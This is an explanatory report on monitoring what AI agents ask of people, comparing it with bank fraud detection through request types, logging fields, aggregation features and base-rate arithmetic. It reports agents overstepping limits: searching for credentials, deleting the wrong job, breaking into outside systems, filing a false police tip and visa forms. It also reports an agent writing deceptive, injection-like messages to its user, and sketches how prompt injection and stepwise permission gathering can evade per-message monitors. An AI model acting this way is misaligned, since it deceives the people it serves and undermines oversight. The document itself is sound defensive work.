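# Monitoring what AI agents ask of humans, with lessons from financial fraud detection

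## What AI agents ask of people, and why fraud detection is a useful comparison

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to do things such as run commands, read files, send messages and fill in forms. It often needs something that only a person can supply, such as a permission or a password, and asks for it. Most of these requests are routine, but some could mislead the person who receives them. One possible safeguard is a monitor, which is software that reads the requests and flags suspicious ones for a human reviewer. Banks have used similar monitors on payments for decades, and their experience is a useful guide to how much such a system can catch and how many false alarms it might raise.

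Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. Halfway through, it tells an employee that it needs the administrator password "to finish the migration". This may be true, since the old database may refuse every other account. But the agent might send the same message after misreading an error message, or when an account with fewer privileges would do, or because a web page it opened an hour earlier contained hidden instructions to collect passwords. To tell these cases apart, the employee would need to check the ticket that set the task, the error log and whatever the agent had read before it wrote, and has probably looked at none of them. For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. They found that people build their understanding of an agent mainly from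 what they can watch and review, and that its decisions and use of data remain much less clear to them.

### Five kinds of request

A request here means any message in which an agent asks a person to do, approve, reveal or pay for something. The request channel is every route by which these messages reach people: permission prompts, chat, email, tickets and hiring marketplaces.

Many requests ask a person to approve an action. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can show the user a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default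 in Claude Code*, reports that users refuse 3% of single permission requests but 39% of whole plans, so the form of a request seems to affect how closely people examine it. A classifier now makes many of these decisions by default, so people see fewer routine prompts but still receive the other kinds of request.

A request to grant access goes further than a request for a single action, because the person gives lasting access through a password, a key or membership of an administrators' group. The migration message is a request of this kind. Other requests ask for information, as when an agent booking a flight wants the traveller's passport number. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts. One emerging threat it lists is that people disclose sensitive information to AI applications for convenience, often because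 they trust the software as they would a person. Requests to pay could arise in any office that lets an agent handle purchasing. For example, the agent might tell the accounts department to settle an invoice with new bank details.

Finally, agents ask people to do things in the physical world. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 tasks from RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for agents to hire human workers. One account offered $10 for GPS-tagged photographs of a glacier. Another wanted someone in Barcelona to hand a specific item to a specific person at an exact time. An automated pipeline posted seven tasks that required workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where software collected them. Of the 303 tasks, 99 arrived through programming interfaces rather than the website, although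 a person may have been behind some of those. Workers had no way to tell whether a person or an agent had posted a task, and the site's data described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 cases.

The kinds of request overlap. One task on the marketplace offered $60 for help with a one-time passcode, the short code that a bank or website sends to confirm a login. Anyone who reads out such a code both discloses information and grants access.

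### Manipulation and its lookalikes

Manipulation means getting a person to act by misleading them or exploiting a weakness in their judgment, rather than by giving them true and relevant reasons. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) define AI manipulation similarly in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, as a system covertly steering the user towards an objective the user cannot see. They built an agent with a harmful hidden objective and had 488 people ask it for advice. The tactics they are concerned about include flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, none of which requires an outright lie. A participant in their pilot study described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

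Honest persuasion can also put pressure on people. Suppose an agent tells an employee, "The old server shuts down at midnight and 4,000 records have not moved." This pressures the employee, but if it is true, the employee should know it. A detector that flags urgent language will flag both this message and one that invents the deadline.

An honest mistake is harder to tell from deception, because the person ends up misled either way. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for part of a test environment. If the agent asks for permission to delete the resource because it belongs to the test environment, its statement is false but fits the information it had. If the agent had already read that colleagues were using the resource, the same statement would look more like deception.

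An overeager agent asks for more than the task needs, such as the administrator password when read-only access would do, though its stated reason may be entirely true. Anthropic's incident log contains similar cases. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another, which a user had told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and overeager requests are allowed but go beyond what the user intended.

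A monitor can observe text and context but not intent. It can flag a request when the stated reason does not match the agent's records or the thing requested does not fit the task. Anthropic's classifier has less need to distinguish causes because it blocks dangerous actions, and blocking works equally well against overeagerness, mistakes, a misaligned model and prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in a file or web page to hijack the agent). The cause matters more for requests. It may be right to flag all mismatched requests, but counting every flag as manipulation would overstate how common manipulation is and lead people to look for the wrong remedy. Requests that result from prompt injection should still be counted as manipulation, because the person reading them is deceived even though the deception began with a third party.

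At least one agent has been observed aiming deceptive text at its user. OpenAI staff who monitor the company's internal coding agents report that some tried to "prompt inject users". In one instance, a model had received hundreds of messages asking for the time, apparently from an automated loop rather than a person. Its replies escalated until it told the sender to delete a folder of login keys without asking first, and wrote that an angry user insisted on overriding the developer's instructions and was threatening dismissal. The staff thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. At least one reader of their account disagreed, and thought the model was trying to make the messages stop. A monitor would have been right to flag the replies under either interpretation.

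### How a bank gets from a transaction to a decision

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control on card payments. The terminal first checks the card's status, the balance, the spending limit and, for chip cards, the PIN. The payment then goes through blocking rules written by people. For example, a rule might deny any internet payment on an unsecured website. Because these rules refuse payments outright, they have to be quick and raise very few false alarms.

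If the payment passes, the bank authorises it and continues checking it. It updates the record with the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day and the locations of recent payments. Scoring rules and a learned detector (a model trained on labelled examples) then estimate how suspicious the payment is. In the handbook's example, a payment scores 0.95 out of 1 if it comes less than an hour after one on a different continent.

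In the system that *ARMS* (2020) describes, rules combine the model's score with facts such as the amount, and then accept the payment, decline it or raise an alert. One payment can trigger rules that contradict each other, so the rules have priorities. An alert goes to an investigator, who looks through the card's recent payments, calls the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent. Some banks alert the customer first, and specialists take over if the customer does not respond, as *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes. The findings usually return to the system as new rules or training data, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), which also stresses the value of investigating a random sample, since existing models may miss new kinds of fraud.

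The Fraud Detection Handbook notes that fraud investigators can check only a few alerts per day and might start to ignore them when too many prove false. Every monitor with human reviewers therefore has an alert budget, the number of alerts those reviewers can examine properly in a given time.

Most of this carries over when the thing being checked is an agent's request rather than a payment, from the simple rules at the start to the labels that come back at the end. The exception is the phone call, which works for payments because a cardholder knows whether they bought the television. An employee whom an agent has misled will sincerely confirm that they meant to send the password.

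### Why scams are a closer match than stolen cards

Banks have the same difficulty with authorised payment scams, in which a fraudster deceives a customer into making the payment, so the order the bank receives really does come from its customer. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates these scams from unauthorised fraud, where a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission. In 2025 the UK had 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud, with losses of £703.4 million, or about £184 a case. It had 248,070 cases of authorised scams, with losses of £576.4 million, or about £2,300 a case. Losses from authorised scams rose 19% in a year, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5%.

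The pattern is similar elsewhere in Europe. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), which summarises a report by European regulators, says that the criminal issues the payment order in most card fraud, while manipulation of the payer accounts for more than half of credit transfer fraud by value. The European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the bodies behind that report, confirms that strong authentication has helped against fraud but warns that criminals now also manipulate legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent transactions. Proving who approved a payment does not help when the legitimate user was deceived into approving it.

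UK Finance further divides authorised scams into two types, a distinction that is also useful for agents. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone legitimate, such as a solicitor, and a criminal diverts the money. In malicious payee fraud, the money goes where the victim intends, but the purpose is a sham, such as a fake investment. Redirection has fallen from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter, and checks on the payee's name and warnings during payment can help prevent it. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. People who believe in the payee tend to go ahead despite warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual.

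An agent that manipulates its own user resembles the malicious payee. The user knows which system is asking and has good reason to trust it, so a check on the sender's identity will pass. An outsider who imitates a company's agent is closer to redirection, and an identity check could detect the imitation.

A company that runs an AI agent has one advantage over a bank in that it can log the persuasive message itself, along with what the agent had read before sending it. A bank usually sees the payment but not the conversation that led to it. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) covers customer-service calls in which staff must work out the scam as the customer gradually explains how the contact began, who the other party claimed to be and what they wanted. In one example, a scammer had demanded a $500 gift-card payment to prevent a shutoff, which the bank's records would show only as a gift-card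 purchase. The company running the agent, however, may not see what the person did after receiving the message, particularly if they replied by phone or in another application.

### Measuring a detector

Each request is either manipulative or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not, which gives four outcomes. The numbers in brackets come from the marketplace study, where Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven screening rules to their 303 tasks. They were looking for security-relevant abuse, which is broader than manipulation, but the arithmetic is the same.

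| | Monitor flags it | Monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | Caught (51) | Missed (0) |
| **Harmless** | False alarm (1) | Correctly passed (251) |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of manipulative requests that the monitor flags, here 51 of 51. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 1 of 252, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are manipulative, here 51 of 52, or 98%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are manipulative, which for abuse on the marketplace was 51 of 303, or 17%.

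There is little reason to expect results this good in an office. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, confirmed two borderline tasks as abuse only after the rules had flagged them, and did not count obvious spam as false alarms. They report their single false alarm as both under 2% (one of 52 alerts) and 0.3% (one of 303 tasks), but neither is quite the false-alarm rate. The confusion matters little when abuse is this common, but when real cases are rare, a percentage of alerts and a percentage of tasks differ greatly.

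"False positives" can refer to two different rates. In banking, "95% false positives" usually means that 95 of every 100 alerts turned out to be harmless, which is a precision of 5%. When Anthropic reports 0.4% false positives for its classifier, it means that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. One system can have both rates. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, so its detection rate was 83%. If a monitor with the same detection rate and 0.4% false positives screened 100,000 requests, of which 25 were manipulative (a number invented for the example), it would catch about 21 manipulative requests and raise about 400 false alarms, so about 95% of its alerts would be false.

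### Where the comparison may fail

Fraudsters are many different people, whereas thousands of agents may be copies of one model and act alike. Wording that gets past the monitor once may therefore get past it everywhere on the same day. But one confirmed case can also lead investigators to many others. Investigators can't rely on display names to tell which requests share a source. The busiest agent account on the marketplace, for example, posted 20 tasks under three display names, typically 28 seconds apart.

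Developers can retrain agents, a remedy banks don't have against criminals. After retraining, however, the old labelled cases describe a model that is no longer running. Training an agent against the monitor's verdicts could also go wrong if the agent learns to phrase its requests so that they pass.

Confirmed cases are also scarce. UK banks recorded 248,070 authorised scams in a single year. Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions had 52, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Those 52 are also examples of overeagerness, not manipulation. Banks sometimes wait years for a scam to be confirmed, because victims of investment and romance scams can take that long to realise what happened, according to UK Finance. But people tend to notice missing money eventually, while someone who approved an action for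 a false reason may never find out that it was false.

The harm is also often not financial. Jenkins and colleagues argue that breaches by agents include discriminatory outcomes, unsafe recommendations and manipulation itself, as well as security violations and failed tasks. A bank can compare the money it saves with the cost of an investigator's time. It is much harder to put a value on the harm from a disclosed passport number, or from a parcel that a stranger delivered without knowing why, and so to decide how many false alarms would be reasonable to prevent one such case.

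## Recording requests and linking the ones that belong together

A monitor has only text and context to work with, so its accuracy depends first on what the company records. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends logging what agents do, but refers readers to government guidelines and a list of commercial products for the details. For requests, the useful fields are those a careful reviewer would want when telling a fair request from a misleading one.

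### What to record for each request

The table shows a possible record for the migration agent that wanted an administrator password. The details are invented.

| Field | Example | What a detector can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text, as the person saw it | "I need the administrator password to finish the migration tonight. No other account can export the records." | Misleading wording, and copies of it sent to other people |
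| Agent and task | Migration agent, ticket 4412 | Other requests from the same agent or for the same task |
| Recipient and channel | Database engineer, company chat | One person receiving many requests, or an agent trying a second person after a refusal |
| What the agent asked for | Administrator password, old database | How much damage a wrong answer could do |
| Stated reason | No other account can export the records | A claim to check |
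| Urgency | "Tonight" | A deadline that the ticket does not mention |
| What the agent had authority to do | Read the old database, write to the new one | Requests that go beyond the task |
| What the agent had done and read | One failed login with the read-only account; three web pages | Evidence for or against the stated reason |
| Answer | Password sent after 40 seconds | Whether the request succeeded, and how long the person took over it |

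The log casts doubt on the stated reason, because it shows that the agent tried the read-only account once, failed to log in, and so never learned whether that account could export the records.

The text a person reads can differ from the text the model produced. A chat program may shorten a long message or hide a web address behind a link, and a permission prompt may show a summary of a command instead of the command itself. If the log holds only the model's output, a reviewer may judge a different message from the one the person saw.

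The record of what the agent did should come from the software that runs its tools, not from the agent. An agent that has misread an error message will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so the summary will match the reason it gave for its request.

The log should include refusals too. If one engineer refuses an agent's request and the agent makes the same request to another an hour later, there may be a good explanation, such as the first engineer having suggested the second. But the pattern is worth checking, and the company can't see it if it logs only the requests that people granted.

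### Three permissions that add up to control

Even a full record of one request may not be enough. Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test in the code of a company's website. On Monday it asks Priya, a developer, for permission to change the code. She agrees because every change needs approval before it can go live. On Wednesday it asks Tom, who manages the approval rules, to let the system automatically approve changes from the agent's account, so that nobody has to sign off spelling corrections. He agrees because he believes the agent can edit only the help pages. On Friday it asks Ana, in operations, to let approved changes go live overnight without waiting for her. She agrees because she assumes a person has looked at each of them.

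The agent can now write any code and have it approved without review and running on the live website by morning. Each of the three people relied on a restriction that another of them lifted.

A detector that scores each message separately would find little wrong. The stated reasons could all be true, nothing is urgent, and permissions like these are ordinary in a software company. The danger shows only when someone lists what the agent can do with all three permissions. The requests may not be manipulation, since an overeager agent could collect the same permissions by removing one obstacle after another. A reviewer should still see the case, and could ask why fixing a test required automatic publication.

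### How card-fraud systems connect payments

Banks have a similar problem, because a fraudulent payment can look ordinary on its own. Many of their machine-learning detectors use decision trees, which sort payments through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) explains that such a model can analyse only the current payment unless the bank also supplies a profile, a set of statistics about the customer's past behaviour.

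Most of these profiles rely on aggregation, which condenses recent payments into a few numbers. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) traces the approach to Whitrow and colleagues, who built an "activity record" for each account from measures such as the number of recent payments and their total value. Giving a detector the entire series of payments would be impractical because it contains too many values and the payments vary too much. In two case studies on real data, aggregation beat payment-by-payment detection in many circumstances but not all, and the length of the period over which payments were aggregated had a large effect. Aggregation worked especially well with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. It also does not require precise labels, which is useful for monitoring agents because confirmed cases are scarce.

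The basic calculation needs a key, such as a card number, and a window of length w, such as 24 hours. For a payment at time t, it counts the payments with the same key whose time s satisfies t − w ≤ s < t, or adds up their amounts. The condition s < t excludes later events. Without it, a detector could learn from information it would not have in real use, and its test results would look too good. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), which applies customer histories to payments made by AI agents, also uses only earlier transactions.

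Payments can be linked by something other than the customer. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) calculates 24-hour counts and totals for each cardholder and again for each payment terminal. If criminals use many stolen cards at one shop, each card may show only one odd payment while the terminal shows dozens.

A count is easier to interpret when compared with a normal value. *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (2024), which uses data from the bank ING, compares a customer's average payment over the past seven days with the average over a longer period. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) reports that some systems check whether a payment falls within the customer's usual hours. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (2017),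 by Weston, Hand and colleagues, compares each account with others that have behaved similarly in the past and flags accounts that depart strongly from their group. A sudden rise in spending before a holiday then looks less suspicious, because spending also rises in the similar accounts.

Totals don't show the order of events. *Multiple perspectives HMM-based feature engineering for credit card fraud detection* (2019) points out that a common fraud starts with small payments to test a stolen card and continues with a large one. The same payments in the opposite order would produce the same total. To capture the order, the paper adds features from hidden Markov models, which estimate how likely a sequence is. A simpler feature is the time since the previous payment, which is useful because frauds tend to come in bursts.

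Graphs connect accounts that share no payments. The 2020 survey of machine-learning methods describes one design in which each cardholder and merchant is a point, and a line joins a cardholder to a merchant if they have done business. The line's weight grows with the volume of payments and decays exponentially with time. If the weight halves every week, for example, a payment from three weeks ago counts one eighth as much as a payment made today.

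Investigators also draw graphs of what suspects share. McKenzie, who spent several years at the payments company Stripe, reports in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* that fraudsters often use the same incorporation agents, mail services, accountants and lawyers. Charting these connections often exposes a whole network, even when the chart is drawn on "butcher paper", and language models have made the work much cheaper.

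### Turning the techniques into features for requests

Each technique has a counterpart for agents, and a company can apply it to the agent, the recipient or the goal that the requests serve.

| Technique | Per agent | Per recipient | Per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent counts | Requests sent in the past day | Requests received from any agent in the past day | Requests about the same system or ticket |
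| Running totals | Permissions the agent now holds | Approvals and secrets this person has given | Everything agents can now do to the system |
| Timing and order | Small requests followed by a large one | Several requests within minutes | A new request soon after a refusal by someone else |
| Comparison with normal | The agent's past tasks, and agents on similar tasks | Requests that colleagues in the same job receive | Earlier tasks of the same kind |
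| Graph links | Shared login keys, parent tasks or web pages read | People whom the same group of agents contacts | Different agents asking about one system |

In the website example, counts per recipient don't help, because Priya, Tom and Ana each received one request. The agent made three requests in five days, which could be normal. The running total for the website is the useful feature, because after Friday it includes permission to change code, to have the changes approved and to publish them.

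However, the risk from several permissions can't be added up like a series of payments. Permission to change code and permission to publish it may each be minor but together be decisive. Someone who understands the website therefore has to list the dangerous combinations, and any that nobody thought of will get through. The time window also needs to change, because a permission remains usable until someone withdraws it, whereas a completed payment gives the payer no further power over the account. A 24-hour window would have dropped Monday's request long before Friday's arrived. Fading weights make sense for contacts between agents and people, but a lasting permission should keep its full weight until it ends.

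An agent that a company started this morning for one job has no history of normal behaviour, so the monitor has to compare it with other agents on similar jobs. But if those agents are copies of one model and an update makes them all start asking for administrator passwords, no single agent will stand out. Comparing the new version's requests with the old version's on the same kinds of task would reveal the change. The monitor can learn little about an agent from the hour of its request, since the agent may work day and night. The hour can still matter, because an engineer who gets a request at three in the morning may be too tired to question it.

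The goal is the hardest of the three to record, because no field in a message contains it. A ticket number or the name of the affected system can stand in for it. Agents sometimes hand parts of a job to other agents. If three different agents had approached Priya, Tom and Ana, even a count of requests per agent would have been one each. A shared parent task would connect those requests, and something the agents had all read might connect them too. If four agents open the same web page and then ask four people for passwords, the page may contain hidden instructions.

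Some links mean very little. McKenzie mentions that many technology start-ups have the address 548 Market Street in San Francisco because a popular mail service operates there. Similarly, every agent in a company may use the same ticket system and write to the same help desk. If those links are treated as suspicious, the graph will join all of the agents' requests together, so common links should carry less weight than rare ones.

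### Requests that the monitor misses

All of this assumes that the requests reach the monitor. OpenAI checks agents that use its Astra models for signs that they have misinterpreted their instructions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, this system covers requests that developers' software sends through the Responses application programming interface (API), but not those sent through the Chat Completions API, where other safety checks still apply. OpenAI can stop a Responses API conversation automatically only if the software uses persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction, which carry context from one call to the next. These features let the system link a new call to the conversation it continues. Without them, it can only send an alert.

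OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the monitoring more narrowly, saying that it applies to the Responses API when the software uses one of the three features. A company whose software uses none of them should not count on receiving alerts until it has confirmed that they arrive. Alerts from API projects and from ChatGPT or Codex workspaces also need separate set-ups, so a company that connects only one will miss part of its agents' activity.

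Even with full coverage, this service would not replace a log of requests. An alert gives a category of concern rather than a transcript. OpenAI warns that alerts "do not provide a complete audit history" and advises developers to keep the records they need. Its examples are about data and destructive changes, so a company can't assume the system would also detect an agent misleading a colleague.

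Anthropic had logs of an agent misleading outsiders but took more than two months to find the case. On 18 July 2026, the company was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and performed example tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model came across a police page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. It left the contact fields empty.

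The message went into the police department's tip records, and the email announcing it went to spam. Anthropic found the case on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Most accounts say Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, though Anthropic gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

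The case shows which fields would have mattered. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open accounts or log in to them, type in personal data or make any "destructive" submission, but had not told it to avoid forms. Checking the tip against the agent's authority might therefore have let it through, but checking it against what the agent had done and read would have caught it, because the model had not seen anyone in that street and the page contained no description for anyone to match. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, but the police could not have known that from the form.

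The delay came from the order in which people read the logs. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving scenarios it considered lower-risk until last. The article also cites press reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. Counting submissions per recipient could have raised an alert during August. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

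Searches of old logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that the company had not identified as having internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for closer review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

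Small gaps in monitoring can matter when manipulation is rare. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local set-ups, according to the trade site IT Brief UK. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 requests, 25 of them manipulative, 0.1% would be 100 requests, enough to include all 25. A random gap would be extremely unlikely to include them all, but agents in unusual set-ups may behave differently from the rest.

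Conversations can also leave a monitored channel halfway through. An agent might ask an employee to continue by phone or to reply to an outside address, as some tasks on the RentAHuman marketplace required. The company can still capture the agent's side of the exchange, even if the reply goes elsewhere, by recording messages in the tools the agent uses to send email, place calls and submit forms, instead of relying on each application that receives them. It can also log each proposal to change channels as a separate event. Many will be innocent, because a phone call is often quicker, but one that comes just before a request for a password deserves more attention.

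### The privacy of the people who receive requests

A monitor that reads requests and answers also reads what people write to agents. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal monitor sees the full conversation, including the user's messages and the output of tools, while human reviewers see only interactions that appear problematic. This limits how much people read, but each false alarm still exposes a harmless conversation to a reviewer, which would happen about 400 times in the example with 100,000 requests.

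Employees can learn from their employer that such a monitor exists, but outsiders may not know they are dealing with an agent. A customer who tells a booking agent that she needs an aisle seat because of an illness has no reason to expect that a security team might read her explanation. A company could record the agent's messages in full but keep only the type of each outsider's reply, such as "agreed" or "gave passport number", unless the request raises an alert.

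The person's answer is the most sensitive field in a case. If the log copies passwords that employees send, an attacker or another agent could steal them from it. The log can instead record that someone sent a password without storing the password itself. If investigators need to know whether two people gave away the same password, software can store a keyed fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the password with a secret key. Identical passwords produce identical codes, and someone who steals the log but not the key can't easily recover the passwords.

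A history kept for each recipient can reveal that agents keep approaching one tired administrator, but a manager could also use it to rank employees by how carelessly they approve requests. Employees who expect to be ranked may stop reporting their mistakes, and the company would lose some of its few confirmed cases. To reduce this risk, the monitor can do most of its counting with code numbers instead of names and show a name only to a reviewer investigating an alert.

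Deleting everything quickly would protect people best, but it would remove the records needed to link requests. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, under which an alert can arrive without a reason. A company that erased its log every night could not have connected Priya's permission with Ana's. A company could instead delete the full conversations after a few weeks and keep a short entry for each permission (who granted it, to which agent, for which system and when) until someone withdraws the permission.

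## Estimating how rare manipulation is, and how many false alarms follow

A company can count the requests its agents send from its logs, but it can't tell from the logs how many are manipulative. The manipulative share, called the base rate, largely determines whether reviewers spend their time on real cases or on harmless messages. Nobody seems to have measured it for agents' requests, so a company has to plan for a range of values.

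### How the base rate limits precision

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N requests, bN are manipulative, and the monitor flags bdN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and the monitor flags (1 − b)fN of those. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company's agents send one million requests a month, and 1 in 10,000 is manipulative. Suppose also that the monitor catches 83% of manipulative requests and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic measured for a classifier that judges agents' actions, not their requests. The monitor would catch 83 of the month's 100 manipulative requests and miss 17. It would also flag about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers would therefore receive about 4,083 alerts with a precision of 2%, or about 48 false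 alarms for each real case.

The next table repeats the calculation for base rates ten times higher and ten times lower. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which half of the alerts would be real.

| Base rate | Manipulative requests | Caught | False alarms | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% | 0.08% |
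| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% | 0.0008% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because almost all requests are harmless in every case. Catching more of the manipulative requests doesn't improve precision much. At 1 in 10,000, a monitor that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 2.4%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 4%, but the rate would have to fall by a factor of 48 for half of the alerts to be real.

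The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × d / f

For this monitor, d / f is 0.83 divided by 0.004, or about 208. An alert therefore multiplies the odds that a request is manipulative by about 208, whatever the base rate. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to only about 1 to 48. Half of the alerts would be real if about 1 in 200 requests were manipulative.

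The absence of an alert also provides less reassurance than it might seem to, because a request picked at random before any screening was already 99.99% likely to be harmless. Among the 995,917 requests that the monitor passes, 17 are manipulative, or about 1 in 59,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

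Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions with the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%, so false alarms limit the detector far more than misses do. Axelsson compared this target with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close.

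A false-alarm rate should be judged against the expected rate of real cases. If 0.01% of cases are real, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces about forty false alarms for every real case.

### Base rates in payment fraud

Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions, but banks can count the frauds that come to light. The EBA's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), prepared with the European Central Bank, covers payments in the European Economic Area (EEA) during 2024. As an illustration, the last column below applies the example monitor, which no bank uses, to each base rate by number.

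| Type of payment | Fraud by number | Fraud by value | Precision of the example monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All card payments | 0.015% (1 in 6,500) | 0.033% | 3% |
| Remote card payments, such as online purchases | 0.068% (1 in 1,500) | 0.091% | 12% |
| Other card payments, mostly in shops | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) | 0.007% | 0.6% |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.005% (1 in 19,000) | 0.010% | 1% |
| Credit transfers | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 0.001% | 0.4% |
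| Direct debits | 0.0004% (1 in 250,000) | 0.001% | 0.08% |

Authorised push payment (APP) scams, the closest match to manipulation by an agent, are in the same range. *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), gives figures for each of the 14 largest banking groups from January to early October 2024. Depending on the bank, customers sent between 30 and 131 scam payments per million, or between 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 7,600. By value, scams took between £14 and £377 of every £1 million sent.

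UK Finance has a more recent figure for cards, but only by value. In 2025, fraud on UK cards amounted to 0.057% of spending.

The fraud rate by value can be higher or lower than the rate by number. The average fraudulent card payment in the EEA was €76, about twice the average card payment, so the rate by value is about twice the rate by number. For credit transfers, the rate by value is lower, because the average fraudulent transfer was €2,155 and the average transfer was €5,370. The rate by value is closer to a measure of harm, but the precision formula requires the rate by number, since each alert takes up a reviewer's time whether the payment is large or small.

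All of these rates count only fraud that got through, whereas a base rate should describe requests before any screening. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money. Card issuers also prevented £1.33 billion of fraud in 2025, against losses of £595 million. Adding the two brings attempted fraud to roughly 0.18% of card spending, more than three times the published rate. A company would similarly undercount manipulation attempts if it looked only at requests that people had granted.

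Manipulation can usefully be counted by case or by request, but the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate must all use the same unit. The 248,070 authorised scams that UK banks recorded in 2025 involved 519,433 payments, about two per case, and romance scams averaged 9.7. Similarly, the three permissions that gave one agent control of a website could count as one case or three requests.

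Even the direction of a trend can depend on how scams are counted. Frontier Economics, the consultancy the PSR appointed to evaluate its reimbursement rules, found that authorised scams fell by £73 million in the year after the rules took effect, compared with April to December 2023. UK Finance's annual report, however, shows a 19% rise in 2025. In a statement on the discrepancy, UK Finance argues that figures based on transaction dates give an incomplete picture. In its annual report, it counts a scam only when the bank confirms it.

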